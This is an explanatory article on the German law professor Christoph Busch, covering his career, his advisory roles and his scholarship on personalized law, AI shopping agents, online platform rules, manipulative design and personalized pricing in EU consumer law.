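# Christoph Busch: career, writings and policy work in European consumer and digital law

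## Who is Christoph Busch, and how did he come to advise on EU consumer law?

Christoph Busch is a German law professor at the University of Osnabrück who writes on consumer contracts, online platforms and artificial intelligence. He directs the university's European Legal Studies Institute and chairs the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV, after its German name), an independent body that advises the German ministry responsible for consumer protection. He also advises the European Commission, which drafts the EU's legislation.

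Busch's work matters for the law on AI because consumer law assumes that the consumer is a human being, an assumption so obvious that lawmakers rarely stated it. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), he calls EU consumer law "human-centric" and asks what happens to it when shopping is done by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement. For example, an online shop in the EU must show customers a button that makes clear that clicking it will cost them money, but an agent that orders through a software interface bypasses the button. Busch helped to write a set of model rules for such agents, and he now sits on a Commission expert group that deals with contracts and AI. None of the bodies he belongs to can pass laws, so his influence depends on whether legislators take the advice.

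### From Münster to Osnabrück

Busch studied law in Münster and at Paris-Nanterre, according to the SVRV's *Prof. Dr. Christoph Busch*, the fullest of his published biographies. The French half explains the title *maître en droit*, a French law degree, that he puts after his name. The library service EconBiz gives his year of birth as 1975 and dates his doctorate, at Bielefeld, to the winter semester of 2007/2008. (The Christoph Busch born in 1973, whose entry is in the criminology database KrimDok, is a political scientist. A third one does biometrics.)

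Busch's dissertation was published in 2008 as *Informationspflichten im Wettbewerbs- und Vertragsrecht* ("Information duties in competition and contract law"). Information duties are legal obligations on a trader to tell the consumer certain things before they make a contract, such as the full price or who the seller is. In German law, they appear in both the Civil Code (BGB), which governs contracts, and the Unfair Competition Act (UWG), which governs how businesses may behave on the market. If a shop doesn't disclose a compulsory fee, a rival or a consumer association can take it to court under the UWG for unfair competition, while the BGB governs the matter between the shop and its customer. Lawyers mostly studied the two statutes separately.

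Busch argued that competition law, which protects the order of the market, and contract law, which protects the individual's freedom to decide, belong together as a "functional unity". According to the synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's, he traced the same patterns of argument through the court decisions and scholarship of both fields, developed common criteria for when an information duty is justified, and sketched a path to a single "comprehensive information regime" for lawmakers and scholars to build. The EU's then recent directive on unfair commercial practices made this work urgent. The book is a technical study of a German problem, but its underlying question of what a seller must tell a buyer, and why, returns in his later work on platforms and AI.

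He then completed his habilitation, the German post-doctoral qualification for professors, at Osnabrück. Candidates normally write a second major thesis and, if successful, receive a *venia legendi*, a license to teach particular subjects. For example, *Habilitationen seit 1969* (2020), a register from Universität Münster's law faculty, lists Wolfgang Mincke's July 1983 habilitation with a thesis on the history of the law of liens and a license to teach civil law, legal theory, private international law and comparative law. Busch's biographies don't give the date of his habilitation or the subject of his thesis.

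According to his European Law Institute biography, Busch has been a full professor since 2013 and director of the European Legal Studies Institute since 2021. His chair covers European private and commercial law, as well as private international law, the rules for deciding which country's law applies to a cross-border dispute.

### An institute that writes model laws

The Osnabrück institute partly explains how a contract lawyer came to advise the EU. An older description of the institute, hosted by the European Law Institute, gives comparative private law as its main field. The method is to take a concrete problem, compare how each country's law solves it, and see whether the laws differ in substance. Often they reflect only different opinions about how to reach the same result. Christian von Bar, then the director, had co-founded and chaired the Study Group on a European Civil Code, a network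 of more than 100 jurists from every EU country. The group had a grant from the European Commission and produced the academic Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of model rules for European private law.

Osnabrück lawyers were drafting model law with European Commission funding before Busch held a chair there. In the more recent student guide *University of Osnabrück*, the institute describes EU law and digitalization as central to its work and mentions contributing to model rules and legislation and advising institutions and companies.

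The European Law Institute (ELI), a second body with a similar name, matters even more to his career. It is an association of lawyers that drafts model laws for Europe, which are not binding unless a legislator adopts them. Busch joined its Council in 2017 and became co-chair of its digital law group in 2018. He also co-chaired the working group behind its model rules on online platforms. The science news service idw carried a photograph of Busch and two other Osnabrück professors on the ELI's governing body, von Bar and Hans Schulte-Nölke. Schulte-Nölke had moved in 2008 from Bielefeld to Osnabrück, the two universities where Busch took his doctorate and his habilitation.

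Busch has since left the Council. The biography printed with his July 2026 paper describes him as a Fellow and former Council member. His ELI biography still lists him as a Council member, but it is older and describes a book from 2021 as his latest.

### Abroad

Much of his comparative work concerns East Asia. In January 2018 he began a two-year project with Korean colleagues on consumer law for online platforms, according to Osnabrück University's *Consumer Law for Online Platforms* (2018). The project included conferences in Osnabrück and Seoul and was funded by the German Academic Exchange Service and the National Research Foundation of Korea. Universität Osnabrück (2023) advertised a research post at his chair in European private and commercial law, comparative law "especially Japan and Korea", and the regulation of digital platforms. The SVRV's biography adds China to these countries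 and lists undated visiting positions in Kyoto, Seoul, Turin, Warsaw and New Haven.

The only American institution in Busch's biographies is Yale, in New Haven. He has been a fellow of the Information Society Project, a center at Yale Law School that studies law and technology. He was first a visiting fellow and by June 2024 was an affiliated fellow, a title he still held in July 2026. He has remained a professor in Osnabrück throughout.

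### The advisory posts

His most visible post is chair of the SVRV. When it celebrated its tenth anniversary in November 2024, the SVRV (2024) described itself as an independent, interdisciplinary group of nine experts from research and practice. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, had elected the previous chair, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, as federal commissioner for data protection. The SVRV (2024) reported that the remaining members chose Busch to replace her on 31 May 2024, for a term that runs to December 2026. His deputy is Tatjana Halm, a lawyer at the Bavarian consumer advice center.

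The council's work is broader than his own research. When he took over, Busch named insurance against natural hazards and the energy transition as priorities alongside digital markets. At the time, the council advised the environment ministry, which was in charge of consumer protection. By March 2026 it was advising the Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, according to its press release on hazard insurance (SVRV, 2026).

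The council's publications present the joint view of nine people, which may differ from Busch's own. For instance, in *Ein Moratorium der EU-Digitalgesetzgebung ist eine Scheinlösung* (2026), the SVRV, which Busch chaired, contradicted a commission that the economics ministry had set up and urged the government to support new EU consumer legislation. By contrast, the *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Christoph Busch* (2025) is his own expert opinion on a bill to amend the UWG, one of the two statutes in his dissertation. He submitted it to the Bundestag's legal affairs committee in November 2025.

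In Brussels he has belonged to three expert groups of the Commission:

- The Consumer Policy Advisory Group, which belongs to the Commission's justice department. He was a member by June 2024 and still was in July 2026.
- The expert group for the Observatory on the Online Platform Economy, under the department for digital policy. It appears in his ELI and SVRV biographies but no longer in the one from July 2026.
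- The Expert Group on AI Contracting, the newest of them. The Commission set it up under its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, to help draft model contract terms for AI contracting and guidance on how users should choose such systems. The terms will draw on a model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law.

His biographies do not give the dates of these appointments.

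Busch is also a research fellow of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities. CERRE's *Christoph Busch* page lists four reports, on digital identity services (October 2022), harmful online design (May 2024), the future of European consumer protection (December 2024) and consumer law for the digital age (February 2026). He wrote the July 2026 paper on AI agents alone.

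Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members of the think tank CERRE that gave support or input to the series in which Busch's July 2026 paper appeared. CERRE's rules promise strict academic independence, and the views in the paper are Busch's own. Such independence is hard to check from outside, but the paper contains some evidence of it. On one point, Busch goes against the interests of Apple and Microsoft, which both make operating systems. He finds the concern about market gatekeeping "particularly acute" for agents built into a device's operating system.

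He co-founded and edits the *Journal of European Consumer and Market Law*, which reached its fourteenth volume in 2025 and so probably began around 2012. He also sits on the editorial board of the *Journal of Consumer Policy*.

Several collaborators recur in Busch's work. He edited *Algorithmic Regulation and Personalized Law* (2021), a handbook on rules that vary from person to person, with Alberto De Franceschi, an Italian specialist in private law. He wrote the CERRE report on harmful online design with the economist Amelia Fletcher, and Michèle Ledger joined them for the CERRE report of February 2026. Marie Jull Sørensen, Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Christian Twigg-Flesner worked with him on the ELI's model rules for AI shopping assistants. Twigg-Flesner also co-wrote *Rethinking EU Consumer Law* (2018), which Busch cites for the criticism that standard disclosures overwhelm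 people.

### The law he works with

The two main forms of EU legislation are regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, like a national statute. A directive sets a result that each member state must reach through its own law, which is why much of EU consumer law is in the German BGB and UWG. A directive may also forbid national parliaments from going further than it does. The German monograph *Die Irreführung durch Unterlassen zwischen Transparenzgebot und Wahrheitsgebot* explains that, in unfair competition law, member states must stop applying information duties that fall within the directive's scope but have no basis in European law.

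The directive is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), which also bore on Busch's dissertation. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers, and counts leaving out important information as misleading. Its wording is general, so it can cover sales tricks that nobody had thought of in 2005.

The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 (CRD) is more of a checklist. It contains long lists of what an online seller must disclose before the sale, and it gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. Several of its rules specify parts of the seller's online interface. Under Article 8(2), the buyer must "explicitly acknowledge" the obligation to pay, typically by clicking a button. If the seller doesn't comply with this rule, the order does not bind the buyer. Article 11a, a recent addition, requires sellers to make withdrawing online as easy as buying.

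Two regulations from 2022 deal with platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries, from hosting services to social networks and marketplaces. Article 25 bans platforms from using dark patterns, which are website or app designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. Article 31 requires marketplaces to build their interfaces so that traders can meet their own information duties, a technique Busch calls "compliance by design". The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission designates one by one. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above its competitors' products (Article 6(5)).

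On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, a reform of EU consumer law. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues commented on the proposal in *Digitalregeln* (2026) two days later.

EU courts apply these rules by reference to the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The Court of Justice set out this test in 1998, in a case about eggs labelled "six-grain" although the six grains made up only 60 percent of the hens' feed. To decide whether such a label is misleading, a judge considers what the average consumer would expect on reading it, and need not find out what real shoppers believed. Information duties are based on the same model, since disclosure helps only someone who reads it and can use it. Under the UCPD, if a practice foreseeably affects a group that is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the judge considers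 the average member of that group instead.

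## Can legal rules be tailored to the individual?

In his first main line of work, Busch asks whether the law will still need useful fictions such as the average consumer once companies and authorities can easily find out what a particular buyer knows and needs. The alternative is personalized law, whose rules vary with the characteristics of the individual they apply to. Busch took up the idea in a 2016 chapter on information duties and big data, then developed it more generally with Alberto De Franceschi.

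### Why the law deals in types

A statute has to cover many cases its drafters will never see, so they sort people into types, such as the minor, the consumer or the careful driver. Every type fits some people badly. For example, a minimum age of 18 for buying spirits stops some sensible 17-year-olds from buying them and lets some reckless adults do so.

Busch and De Franceschi (2018), in *Granular legal norms*, trace this crudeness to an information problem. They call the use of types "a concession to the imperfections of a legal system administered by humans", because officials know little about individuals and could not process all the details if they had them. In *Implementing Personalized Law* (2019), Busch argues in economic terms that every exception and counter-exception makes a rule harder for legislators to write, for businesses and consumers to follow, and for courts to apply.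 Beyond some point, extra precision isn't worth the added difficulty, and that point depends on how much information people can handle.

The argument for tailoring legal rules is that machines can handle far more detail than people can, so big data and AI could let lawmakers make much finer rules. Busch and De Franceschi use the term "granular legal norm" for a single rule that is tailored to the person with the help of data.

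In *Granular legal norms*, a successor chapter with the same main title, Busch and De Franceschi (2024) conclude that these norms could make the law fairer to individuals without making it less certain. This is their boldest claim, because lawyers usually have to trade fairness to individuals against certainty. A speed limit of 50 is certain but crude. A duty to drive with reasonable care can take account of the driver, but she may learn what it required of her only when a judge decides after an accident. If an algorithm worked out her personal limit before she set off, she would have a rule that was both precise and known in advance, although other drivers would not know her limit.

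*Algorithmic regulation and personalized law*, a handbook edited by Busch and De Franceschi (2021), debates personalized law more than it advocates it. Its fourteen chapters open with three well-known proposals for personalizing the law, followed by a part on critique. Even Christian von Bar, the former Osnabrück director, phrased his title as a question, "Personalization of Tort Law?".

### One insurance policy, two customers

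Busch and De Franceschi take their examples from negligence, inheritance and disclosures. In negligence law, a person who causes an accident generally pays for it if she took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under a personalized standard, a driver whose record indicates that she is more dangerous than others on the same road would have to take more care.

Inheritance law has a standard answer for people who die without a will, and it ignores what they were like. Porat and Strahilevitz, two law professors, proposed in 2014 to fit such default rules to people's personalities, characteristics and past behavior. (How would anyone know what a person would have chosen? For contract terms, they suggested giving a small group of "guinea pigs" plenty of information and time to choose, then applying those choices to people who resemble them.)

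Busch specializes in mandatory disclosures. Behavioral research has repeatedly found that long disclosures overwhelm consumers, a problem known as information overload, and can make their decisions worse. Much of the information is also irrelevant to the person reading it. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, whom Busch cites, suspected that American lawmakers use no other tool so often and with so little success, and they thought that nobody could fix disclosure. Busch is more optimistic and would show each person less information, selected to be more relevant to them.

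One of his examples is travel insurance, extended here to a second customer. Suppose a credit card company offers two cardholders the same policy, which excludes Iraq and skiing accidents. EU law requires the company to describe the policy's main characteristics, so both customers get the same document, with both exclusions somewhere inside. But the company can see from card payments that one customer regularly travels to Iraq and the other spends every February in ski resorts. A granular norm would require it to use that knowledge by putting the Iraq exclusion at the top of the page for the first customer and the skiing exclusion there for the second. The policy, the price and the text of the statute would be the same for both.

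In another of Busch's examples, an online shop could tell a customer that a program runs on the computer she is using, instead of listing operating system versions. In a further example, a retailer that infers from purchases that a customer is pregnant, as the American chain Target did for advertising, could be required to warn her when she orders alcohol or raw-milk cheese. Busch admits that this may seem "a little bit creepy and overly paternalistic". He says only that the law could now require such a warning, and leaves the question of where to draw the line to politics.

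German banking law already has a roughly tailored rule. Passed in 2016, it requires banks to offer advice to customers who have used more than 75 percent of their agreed overdraft for at least six months. Busch suggests adjusting these thresholds to the customer's personality. One study found that extraverts on low incomes spend more on status goods than introverts do, so banks might have to offer these extraverts advice at 60 percent, or after three months. The bank could infer personality from account data or from Facebook and Instagram.

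This is his weakest example. A link between extraversion and spending across a population is weak evidence of how any one extravert spends, and the customer's overdraft is better evidence of trouble than her holiday photos. Philipp Hacker's chapter in the handbook lists the strength of such correlations among the limits of personalized law.

Busch acknowledges that profiles can be wrong. He describes a reader interested in sociology who buys *Love as Passion*, a book by the social theorist Niklas Luhmann, and then keeps getting recommendations for erotic literature. He therefore argues that personalized disclosures should be a "learning" system. Companies would ask some users whether a notice had helped and run randomized trials of different versions, as large websites already do with their products. They would also update the notices as a customer's life changed. Busch warns that without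 such feedback, the algorithm's designers would be guessing what others need to know.

### Harder to enforce

In his chapter of the handbook, Busch (2020) thinks personalized rules might be even harder to enforce than uniform ones. He calls "perfect enforcement" through algorithms a false promise.

With a uniform duty, anyone can check a seller's website against the list in the statute. This matters especially in Germany, which relies on competitors and consumer associations for enforcement. In the insurance example, an inspector would have to find out what the company knew about each cardholder and whether it had drawn the right conclusion. A consumer association cannot see that from outside. Busch concluded in 2019 that public authorities would probably have to take over enforcement and regularly audit the algorithms and the data behind them. Personalized law would thus give consumers better-placed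 warnings but deprive German consumer law of some of its private enforcers, which is a serious loss.

### Privacy, equality and the person who disappears

A company can tailor a warning only to someone it has profiled. Busch asks whether personalized law would simply replace the conflict between certainty and fairness with one between fairness and privacy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't ban profiling, but it restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Using sensitive data, such as health data, in these decisions will often require explicit consent. Busch thinks this requirement could apply even when the original data is not sensitive in itself, as when a shop calculates a pregnancy score from purchases of unscented lotion.

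His solution is a double opt-in. A consumer who refuses profiling gets the standard notice, and a company that profiles nobody may keep using standard notices. But a company that already collects data for advertising would have to use them to inform its customers too, and its duty to each customer would grow with what it knows about her. The principle is attractive because the company would otherwise use its knowledge only to sell. But it relies heavily on consent, and Marietta Auer, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory in Frankfurt, doubts in *Autonomy by Algorithm?* (2022) that consent is a strong enough basis. She points out that people can no longer simply opt out of most digital services. A profile also draws on data about whole groups, so one person's refusal changes little.

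The equality objection depends on how much of the law one wants to personalize. Ben-Shahar (2022), in *What Is Personalized Law?*, summarizes the far more ambitious program that he and Ariel Porat developed. They would consider personal speed limits and drinking ages, and longer withdrawal periods for buyers who are poorer, less educated or prone to error. They make exceptions, notably for most constitutional rights. Ben-Shahar answers the charge that this is unequal by quoting the American judge Felix Frankfurter's remark that there is "no greater inequality than the equal treatment of unequals".

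Hellgardt (2026), in *Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law*, finds this one-sided, because most rules also matter to people other than those they bind. If every driver on the motorway has a different speed limit, nobody can tell who is breaking the law. Each driver knows her own duties but can no longer rely on anyone else's, so the promise of undiminished legal certainty fails. A 25-year-old whom a personalized rule bars from buying alcohol may also feel publicly degraded.

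Alexander Hellgardt, a law professor in Augsburg, also argues that confident shoppers don't need all of consumer law's protection, but because they belong to the same group as vulnerable shoppers, everyone gets average prices and terms. If the law takes confident shoppers out of that group, vulnerable shoppers have to pay for their own protection through higher prices or accept weaker rights. He calls this redistribution "from the bottom up". Francesco Denozza and Mariateresa Maugeri devote a chapter of the handbook to such cross-subsidies.

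Hellgardt includes standard sets of information for buyers among the rules he has in mind, but his objections apply with much less force to Busch's proposals than to Ben-Shahar's. A prominent warning about Iraq takes nothing away from the skier. Hellgardt distinguishes Ben-Shahar's individual rule for each person from "granular law", which divides the existing legal categories more finely. Busch does not distinguish between the two in his terminology, but the overdraft rule clearly just divides a category more finely, and his 2019 proposals deal with information that consumers may decline to have personalized.

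Another critic, Eidenmueller (2022), argues in *Why Personalized Law?*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Porat, that precision cannot justify a rule because someone must first decide what the rule is for. He considers maximizing social welfare their best justification for personalized law, but warns that a state that pursued it without compromise through personal commands would end in "a totalitarian dystopia". He would rather have states regulate the personalization that powerful companies already practice, including personalized prices.

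Auer's critique goes deepest because she disputes Busch and De Franceschi's starting premise. The first heading of her handbook chapter, *Granular Norms and the Concept of Law* (Auer 2021), is "The Inevitability of Legal Typification". If types are inevitable, they don't exist only because of human limits that better computers could overcome. Her 2022 essay gives a reason. An algorithm matches a person to patterns in data about other people, using criteria such as gender, race, address and financial history, without getting to know her. The individual, Auer writes, disappears behind the profile. A regular customer might once have earned a shopkeeper's goodwill, but she cannot talk her way out of a statistical classification.

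Ben-Shahar claims the opposite. He says that personalized law makes every person "a pool of one" because it weighs many factors and gives each little weight. Auer has the stronger argument, because with Porat and Strahilevitz's guinea pigs, the rule a person receives comes from what similar people chose. But a more modest version of Busch's argument still holds, since finer types may lead to fewer mistakes than crude ones, even if they never fit the individual exactly.

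The objection about discrimination is harder to answer. Auer argues that algorithms can reproduce old prejudices while appearing scientific, and that victims have nobody to hold responsible because no person intended the result. Ben-Shahar accepts that personalized law must not classify people as dangerous merely because of discriminatory policies towards them. Busch wants his audits to check that the data are unbiased, which could catch a skewed data set but would not give an individual customer a way to prove that the system had wronged her.

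Auer also thinks the rule of law is at stake, a concern she repeats in *The future of the law* (Auer 2024). The Oxford legal philosopher Timothy Endicott puts it most bluntly, arguing that law governs a community through general rules for classes of persons, so personalizing law "actually means getting rid of it".

### Letting the buyer's agent choose

Busch has kept the question open in his later research, including his program "Granular Society – Granular Law?", which the Volkswagen Foundation funds under a Momentum Grant. In the fall of 2025 he and Hellgardt held a conference in Berlin on equality in a society that values uniqueness. In *The Law between Singularity and Equality*, Busch and Hellgardt (2026) argue that general rules protect privacy, because when a rule ignores a fact about a person, nobody needs to find that fact out. This reason for general rules does not depend on a lack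 of computing power.

Busch's own contribution to the conference, *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* (2026), proposes a way around much of this difficulty. Traders would publish detailed, structured "agentic disclosures", written mainly for machines, and the buyer's AI agent would pick out what matters to her. An agent can read a thousand items as easily as ten, so information overload becomes a much weaker objection.

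In the insurance example, the company would publish one complete file of exclusions for everybody. The first customer's agent knows that she is flying to Iraq and warns her, while the other customer's agent mentions skiing. The insurer doesn't have to profile either of them. Busch describes this as a move from centralized personalization by traders or regulators to decentralized personalization by consumers and their agents.

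Letting consumers' digital agents personalize the information helps Busch's theory more than he spells out. Every trader again has the same duty, and every consumer has the same right to the information, which removes most of the equality objection. A consumer association could again check a trader's file against a list. Strictly speaking, only the reading of the information is then personalized, and the law is the same for everyone. However, the privacy problem shifts to whoever runs the agent. Busch compares such agents to "digital twins" that learn a consumer's habits and preferences over time, and their operator may hold a fuller profile than any single shop.

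He had sketched something similar for privacy in 2019. Smart buildings and other connected devices would broadcast their data policies in machine-readable form. An assistant on the user's phone would compare these policies with her preferences and refuse on her behalf, asking her only occasionally. A 2002 web standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, let browsers do this with websites. It largely failed because too few companies took part, which suggests that agents will get usable information only if the law compels traders to publish it.

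EU law has begun to require machine-readable information. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires online services to provide their terms in a machine-readable format. A bigger step is the digital product passport, an electronic record of a product's materials, manufacture, sustainability, and options for repair and recycling. It is due to become compulsory for various product categories between 2026 and 2030. Few shoppers would study such a record before buying trousers, but a software agent could use it to find trousers for a buyer who cares about repair.

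Busch rejects the opposite conclusion, that lawmakers might require sellers to disclose less if agents can gather reviews, test reports and price comparisons for themselves. He argues that this would shift the risk to consumers. How well informed a buyer was would depend largely on how well her agent found information, which many people cannot judge. With compulsory disclosure, even a mediocre agent starts from complete information.

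But the agent still has to select the right items. A cheap agent may overlook the skiing exclusion that a better one would have put first, and the insurer will have met its duty in both cases. Busch raises the concerns about inequality, opacity and accountability only against cutting disclosures, yet they apply to his own proposal too. He also leaves open whether agents have human-like biases. A consumer without an agent would be worse off if the detailed file replaced the ordinary notice, since Busch himself says so much detail would be counterproductive for human readers. She would still need a short version, and someone would have to decide what the average consumer wants to find in it.

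## What rules does he want for online platforms and digital sales practices?

Most people still do their own online shopping, on websites and apps that companies design to sell to them. Busch's second main line of work deals with the rules for these companies. He wrote almost all of it with others, and over about ten years its emphasis has shifted from what platforms must tell users to how companies must design their interfaces.

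### Three contracts on one platform

Suppose a customer buys a heater from a small dealer on an online marketplace. Her contract for the heater is with the dealer, and each of them also has a contract with the marketplace. If the heater breaks and the dealer has disappeared, her claim is still against the dealer, even though the marketplace took her money and remains in business.

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Online Platforms* (2019) cover the relationship between platform operators, suppliers and customers in 28 articles. Busch was one of five reporters, who led the team's discussions and wrote up the results. According to the institute's brochure, *ELI Model Rules on Online Platforms* (2020), the project took over a 2016 draft directive, and the institute's members approved the finished rules in February 2020.

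Article 4 requires a platform to tell users the main factors that determine the order of search results and how much each one counts. A hotel site might have to disclose that price matters most, followed by guest ratings and distance. The site may keep its algorithm secret, along with any detail that would help hotels cheat. But if a hotel paid for a better position, the site must disclose that.

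Under the more detailed rules on reviews, the platform must take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to ensure that reviewers have really experienced what they review. It must disclose any benefit a reviewer received, but may not publish the review if the benefit was specifically for praise. It may delete a review only for a legitimate reason, which it must give to the reviewer.

Article 7 is more unusual because it makes reviews portable. A dealer with 2,000 good reviews on one marketplace has a strong reason to stay there even if the fees go up, since she would have no reviews elsewhere. The model rules would let her take the reviews with her. The new platform would have to check that the old one had collected them properly, and mark them as imported.

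Under Article 20, the boldest rule, the heater customer could use her rights against the marketplace as if it were the dealer, provided she could reasonably rely on its having a "predominant influence" over him. Signs of such influence include setting the price, dictating the terms of sale, being able to withhold the dealer's money and hiding his identity until after the purchase. The marketplace could then recover its costs from the dealer, but it would bear the risk that he disappears. This is sensible because a marketplace, unlike a customer, can check dealers and withhold payments.

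In his slides for a talk in New York, *The ELI Model Rules on Online Platforms*, Busch (2026) presents the model rules alongside EU legislation and court cases. Much of the wording is similar, but that doesn't show that the EU followed the institute. On rankings, the reporters borrowed from the EU, since they list among their sources a June 2019 regulation that already required platforms to explain their rankings to business users. The DSA later required platforms to explain their recommender systems (Article 27). Its Article 31, on the design of marketplaces' interfaces, also has a counterpart in the model rules.

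Parliament's position on liability gives a better hint of influence. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for marketplaces to be liable when they have "predominant influence over suppliers", the institute's own phrase. *Platform Regulation Beyond the DSA* (Busch, 2021) puts the two texts side by side. But Parliament wanted this liability only if the customer could not turn to any manufacturer, importer or distributor in the EU, a condition that Article 20 lacks.

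The DSA, adopted in 2022, gives the heater customer no such claim. Under Article 6(3), a marketplace loses its special protection from liability under consumer law only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or someone under its control, was the seller. A 2024 directive on defective products uses the same condition to make platforms pay for some injuries and damage, but it doesn't oblige them to repair a heater. EU law has no general right to move reviews either. Legislators have thus mostly not adopted the most original parts of the model rules.

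### When does persuasion become harmful?

In *Harmful Online Choice Architecture*, Busch and Fletcher (2024) start from the point that every website influences its visitors, because something has to come first on the page. "Choice architecture" means the way a site presents choices, including how many clicks each one takes. Busch and Fletcher avoid the terms "dark patterns" and "deceptive patterns" because they think these may be too narrow.

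In their view, a design can be harmful even if every word on the screen is true and nobody meant any harm. For example, a pop-up that asks the same question for the tenth time can be harmful without deceiving anyone. An airline that pre-ticks the box for travel insurance may only want passengers to think about insurance, but many will buy a policy they don't want. Besides, an authority can rarely prove what a company intended.

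A harmful design needs neither a lie nor a bad intention, which makes it hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising. The legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed that marketing changes what people want, while a dark pattern makes them choose something they don't want. Busch and Fletcher reject this distinction because a design can also change what people want. They think the difference may be a matter of degree and that it depends on the context. For example, a message that only two items are left is useful to someone who needs a present by Christmas, but the same true message in alarming red letters may rush a customer into a purchase.

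To give web designers clearer guidance, Busch and Fletcher would ban the most obviously harmful designs by name. For everything else, they favor the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's standard of professional diligence, under which a trader must avoid reasonably foreseeable harm. Very large platforms would have to do more, since they can afford to test their designs and any harm they cause affects many people.

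Large websites already run such tests, showing one design to some visitors and another to the rest. The tests measure which design sells more, but not whether buyers are glad they bought. Busch and Fletcher suggest adding a short survey right after the choice to find out whether people understood their options and are content. They think regulators should be able to see the results. This is their most practical idea, because it replaces an argument about motives with a question that data can help to answer. But if the design has changed what a person wants, she will probably say she is content, so the survey would miss the case they raise against Luguri and Strahilevitz.

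Busch and Fletcher also wanted courts to accept that the average consumer has ordinary human biases. Some scholars go further and argue that everyone is vulnerable online, but Busch and Fletcher reply that the word "vulnerable" would then lose its purpose. The Court of Justice largely agreed with them in November 2024, when it held in *Compass Banca* that judges may consider biases likely to affect even a reasonably careful person.

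A month later, *Shaping the Future of European Consumer Protection* (Busch and Fletcher, 2024) set out the questions that a Digital Fairness Act would have to answer. Busch and Fletcher left their recommendations to a longer report.

### Buttons, reminders and endless feeds

In their February 2026 report, *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, Busch, Fletcher and Ledger want rules that apply only where there is a real risk, make rights easy to use through screen design, and involve other companies besides the seller.

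For example, the law could require a reminder before a cloud storage subscription renews, but not before a weekly meal box subscription does. Customers may well forget they are paying for storage, but are unlikely to forget a box that arrives every week. The law could also be stricter with contracts that renew for a year than with those that renew for a month. All these subscriptions would have an easy way to cancel online, and app stores could have to make an effort to check that the subscriptions they sell include one.

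Germany has required a cancellation button since July 2022, and its courts are still working out what "easily accessible" means. Busch and colleagues conclude that the EU should avoid such vague wording or add guidance, for example that the button should be at the foot of the page. Precise rules leave designers less freedom and may become outdated. For the timing of reminders, they therefore suggest a delegated act, which the Commission can change more easily than a full law.

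Addictive design is harder to regulate, because the same feature can seriously harm some people but not others. In a survey for the Commission, 31 percent of consumers reported spending more time or money than they intended because of features such as autoplay. But autoplay also helps people relax, and Busch and his colleagues see little difference in principle between autoplay on YouTube and an ordinary television channel.

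They propose a new rule for persuasive features that are designed mainly to keep people engaged and that risk causing overuse or compulsive habits. Companies using such features would have to offer controls, set them to safe defaults and make them slightly inconvenient to switch off. For example, a video feed might stop after half an hour unless the user had changed the setting. Bans would apply only in extreme cases and only to certain users.

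TikTok, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and Apple were among the CERRE members that supported the report or gave input. Its preference for controls over bans suits companies that make money from users' attention. But Busch and colleagues also describe the authorities' cases against TikTok and Temu in some detail and want new duties for both kinds of business. They would also let apps rely on time and spending limits set on the device, which would shift some of the work to Apple.

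### Three buyers and one price

The German counterpart to these papers is the SVRV's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act*, a September 2025 position paper with Busch as one of four main authors. The SVRV wants the EU to fill specific gaps, notably on influencers, subscriptions and personalized prices, and to simplify the rest rather than add another layer of rules. For example, six EU laws restrict manipulative design in different contexts and in different words. The SVRV wants one clear ban in the UCPD, with a list of forbidden practices, and the repeal of some of the scattered provisions.

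It also calls for vague rules to be made precise, arguing that better enforcement alone would not be enough: "Enforcement can only be as good as the rules to be enforced." An authority can do little with a ban if its scope is unclear.

Personalized prices are the most interesting of the gaps. For example, three people might want the same headphones and be willing to pay up to 80, 60 and 40 euros. Each pair costs the shop 20 euros. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, its best choice is 60 euros, which makes a profit of 80 euros from two sales. Charging 80 or 40 euros would make only 60. If the shop knows each buyer's limit, it can charge all three exactly that.

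| Buyer's limit | One price of 60 euros | Personal prices |
|---|---|---|
| 80 euros | Buys and saves 20 | Pays 80 and saves nothing |
| 60 euros | Buys and saves nothing | Pays 60 and saves nothing |
| 40 euros | Does not buy | Pays 40 and saves nothing |
| Shop's profit | 80 euros | 120 euros |

Personalised prices let the third buyer get headphones, which the SVRV counts as a benefit. But the first buyer pays the shop 20 euros more, and the shop also keeps the whole gain from the extra sale. In practice, shops cannot estimate exactly the most each buyer would pay, so some buyers would pay slightly less than their maximum.

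The SVRV also worries about people who don't know what things usually cost. In an ordinary shop, a few price-conscious customers protect everybody else, because the shop would lose them if it charged too much. A shop with personal prices can give these customers a good deal and charge the others more. The SVRV thinks that only about 20 percent of people know prices well, so it expects consumers as a whole to lose. The argument is good, but the 20 percent figure is shaky because it comes from a study in which consumers overestimated prices in almost 80 percent of cases, which doesn't show that only a fifth of people know prices well.

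Under the SVRV's three-part test for personalized prices, customers should easily see that a price is personal, be able to get one that isn't, and have a legal remedy if the shop denies them either. EU law so far requires only a notice, and only for distance sales such as online shopping. The SVRV recommends examining whether to extend this duty to physical shops and to personal coupons and loyalty points. Busch and Fletcher had already doubted that a notice alone helps, because it is unclear what a customer should do with it.

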